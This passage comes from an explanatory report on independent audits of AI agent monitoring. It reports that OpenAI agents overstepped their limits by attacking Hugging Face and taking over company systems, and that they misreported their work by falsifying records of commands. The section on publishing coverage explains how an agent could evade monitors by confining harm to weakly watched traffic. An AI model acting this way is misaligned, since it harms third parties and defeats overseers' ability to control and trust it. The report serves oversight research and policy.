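These checks are better at exposing false claims than omissions. The model chose most of the transcript passages that the investigators read, so the investigators were in much the same position as reviewers who read only a monitor's flags. They also read some passages chosen at random, but Wijk and colleagues don't report how many. The message tracing tested whether any transcripts were missing, but it didn't test whether the model noticed everything important in the transcripts.

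The investigators don't report testing the model on planted transcripts or repeating the analysis with another company's model. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore depends heavily on a model that tended to describe the agents charitably. The evidence for the falsified commands is stronger, because an investigator can check each example against the transcript.

### The terms of the investigation

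The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all their evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agreement limited them to seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI systems.

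In a proposal published after the attack, METR had asked that investigators be able to run the models involved, search their training data, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and they did not examine its training data.

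OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. In return, they could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They state that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

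Critics argued that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent, since OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish and could refuse them access next time. They also objected to the small team, the narrow dates and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though readers can't tell which ones. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked for it.

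The investigators learned on their third visit, after OpenAI had provided the larger set of transcripts, that agents had falsified commands. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, they would have treated those records as genuine in their report.

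## Outside audits of AI companies' monitoring

The Hugging Face investigation began only after an attack. Earlier in 2026, METR had tried a kind of outside assessment that doesn't need an incident to start it and that assessors could repeat on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March.

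### What METR examined at four companies

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It looked at means (what harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite safeguards such as monitoring).

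Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a good deal of confidential information about how the company used and monitored agents. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

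The first of those limits applies only once the company is investigating. OpenAI's staff had several warnings about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but let the evaluation continue. Those agents were in an authorised evaluation, so they don't fully fit METR's definition, but the delay shows how much an agent might do before an active investigation begins. METR's conclusion was also about nine weeks old when it was published, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

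### Why METR expected monitoring to work

METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but that its quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool it. The most direct evidence came from the METR tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, played the part of a misbehaving AI model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort.

But nobody was monitoring the tester's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks monitors reading those would have caught the tester almost immediately. AI models plan in written reasoning, which monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitors.

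This conclusion depends on models being unable to plan an attack without writing the plan down. METR's technical evidence for that was the design of each company's best model, which rules out long chains of step-by-step thought without written reasoning, and the models' performance on four benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing. METR also relied on the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that reads well but omits whatever a monitor would object to.

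The monitors also have to be running wherever the agent is, as OpenAI's were not during the July evaluations.

The three-week test doesn't give a miss rate either. One skilled person looking for weaknesses can show that they exist and how much effort it takes to find them, but not how often the monitors miss an ordinary harmful action. METR notes that the test also covered only a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

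### What the companies could keep out

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR counts this as an improvement, because some earlier agreements required it to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Companies still had other ways to influence what readers learned. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its confidential information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

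METR itself chose to hold some things back. It depends on good relationships with the companies, and it writes that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

 

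If companies can leave an assessment without public notice, the report can make the whole industry look better than it is. Suppose six companies join, and two leave when they see how badly their monitoring has done. Readers would get a report on only the other four. METR gives no indication that this happened, but readers have no way to check. Medical journals deal with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register a trial before it begins. An assessor could likewise publish the list of participants at the start.

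Without comparisons between companies, readers learn that monitoring varied in quality but not which company's was worst, so that company faces little public pressure to improve its monitoring.

METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what future assessments must disclose. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its website now lists Amazon among the companies piloting such assessments.

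### GovAI's five disclosures

METR had confidential access. GovAI examined what people without that access could learn about offline monitoring from the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective the monitoring is overall.

OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports doesn't count harmful actions that both the monitor and employees missed. Suppose agents commit 100 harmful actions, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so its recall is 28% (28 of 100). If employees notice only the obvious ones, OpenAI can truthfully report that the monitor flagged everything employees reported.

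GovAI recommends that companies report four figures and make their test attacks realistic. The table compares these recommendations with what Anthropic has published.

| GovAI's recommendation | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs monitored, by type of deployment | Sampling rates by type of traffic, but not the volume of each type |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Four of five planted transcripts got through the second stage |
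| Share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure |
| Time between an attack and its detection | Times for some individual incidents |
| Synthetic attacks that resemble real ones | Results on invented attacks and on seven real transcripts |

Anthropic comes closest on the first point. On the second, its small test falls short of what GovAI wants, because a person may never read a transcript that gets through the second stage. A summarising tool still picks which of the remaining flags go to researchers. If the tool passed on one flag in ten, about 8% of the planted attacks would reach a person if it chose at random, and 80% if it always ranked attacks first.

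The first three figures multiply to give end-to-end recall, and measuring them would not be expensive. A company can count coverage from its own logs. For the rest, it could plant 100 attacks in the monitored traffic over a year, about two a week. Even if all of them reached Anthropic's researchers, who read roughly 50 trajectories a week, they would add only about 4% to the reading. If the researchers escalated 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the escalation rate would be 50% to 70%. With coverage of 50%, end-to-end recall would be between 25% and 35%. Most of the expense would be writing 100 realistic attacks.

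GovAI's fourth figure leaves out how long a company takes to stop the agent, which can matter more than what the figure includes. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, detection took minutes but stopping the run took hours. Companies would also need to report the time they took to stop the agent.

### Whether publishing coverage helps a model avoid it

A company might object that these disclosures would tell a misaligned model where to misbehave. Models learn from public text, and an agent with web access can read a new report the day it appears. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring depends partly on secrecy.

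The objection is strongest against the first disclosure. Suppose half of an agent's opportunities for harm are in traffic where the monitor has a 90% chance of reading the action, and half are in traffic where the chance is 2%. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of traffic apart faces an average chance of 46%. An agent that can tell them apart can limit its harmful actions to the second kind, which lowers the chance to 2%.

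Publishing only the average would reveal much less, but it would also hide the weak spot from outsiders. A company could publish the average and give the breakdown to an auditor. It could also even out its coverage, since a breakdown doesn't help an agent avoid monitoring if coverage is 46% for every kind of traffic.

The other figures are less useful to an attacker. If the planted attacks stay secret, an agent that learns that reviewers recognise 60% of them can estimate its chance of being caught but doesn't learn how to reduce it. A high published figure might deter the agent, as the announced 20% rate of rechecks may have deterred auditors in Gujarat, though nobody has shown that AI models respond in this way.

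Anthropic has already published its sampling rates by type of traffic, the most sensitive of these figures, so the company would find it hard to argue that the others are too dangerous to release.

### Auditors by 31 December

Until recently, outside assessments happened only when a company agreed to one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

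- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

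Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee review by the same day. These commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

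The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Their task is also loosely defined. They are to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the accord as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

A monitor can operate as intended and still miss serious harm. When Anthropic's second-stage filter dropped the two mass deletions of computing jobs, an auditor could have found that it was operating as intended. That wording is better suited to outages, such as that of the biological weapons filter.

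None of the four layers requires a measured miss rate. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, and the same arrangement gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be lenient.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would give outside checks legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Politico reported that Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own confidential draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

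| Proposal | Who would check | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding standards |
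| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Block a model only above a high threshold of imminent harm |

The SAFE AI Act differs most from the accord. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, want civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators working inside a company could in principle read a random sample of what its monitors passed, plant their own attacks and compare transcripts with network records. They could also grow close to the staff they check. Tirole's work on supervisors suggests moving officials between posts to reduce that risk.

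Most of the act would take effect 18 months after enactment, or in July 2028 if it became law in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but during those 18 months might rely on companies and outsiders to learn when to use them.

Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule blocks a direct bribe, but an evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first'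 approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

Amodei's November 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included evaluators inside companies, mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training.

The published summaries of these proposals don't mention a measured miss rate. A regulator could still add one under the SAFE AI Act, which would let it require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". For example, it could require 95% confidence that a company's monitors and reviewers together recognise at least half of a set of test attacks. With 100 attacks, they would have to recognise at least 59. The company shouldn't write the attacks, since it could pass by choosing easy ones. The evaluator would also need to keep some of them secret, as Apollo Research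 did when it tested Claude Code's classifier.

### How the United States inspects financial auditors

None of the accord's four layers includes a check on the external auditors' work. Financial auditing had the same gap until 2002. American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

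The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and, rather than repeat them in full, concentrate on the difficult parts and read the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They found that the auditor had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%.

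An auditor can reach the right answer on thin evidence, so a 39% deficiency rate doesn't mean that 39% of companies had false accounts. These rates also can't be applied to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. Suppose a quarter of all audits are risky and 60% of those are deficient, compared with 10% of the rest. The deficiency rate across all audits is then 22.5%, but if four fifths of the inspected audits are risky, inspectors will find deficiencies in 50% of the audits they inspect. Correcting for this would require knowing each audit's chance of being selected, as with Pinterest's images.

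Secrecy about the selection matters here too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. They then went back over the working papers for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and other misconduct.

An inspector of AI auditors would also need working papers that show which transcripts the auditors read, how they chose them, which attacks they planted, and what happened to each attack. Without those papers, the inspector could check only whether the final report sounded reasonable.

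The chain of checkers in financial auditing ends with people who can punish failure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and approves its budget, and the SEC answers to Congress and the courts. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and investors can sue both the company and its auditor. The audit firm Arthur Andersen lost most of its business after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, and it never recovered, even though the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction.

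Political accountability can also weaken the inspector. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The provision was removed in the Senate, so the board survived, but its chair left in July at the SEC's request.

Legal liability would work less well for AI agents. People often discover false accounts when a company runs out of money, but they may never find a subtle flaw that an agent puts into a safety experiment. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have sued under such a law after July's attack, but if an agent sabotages its own developer's research, there may be no outsider with a reason to sue.
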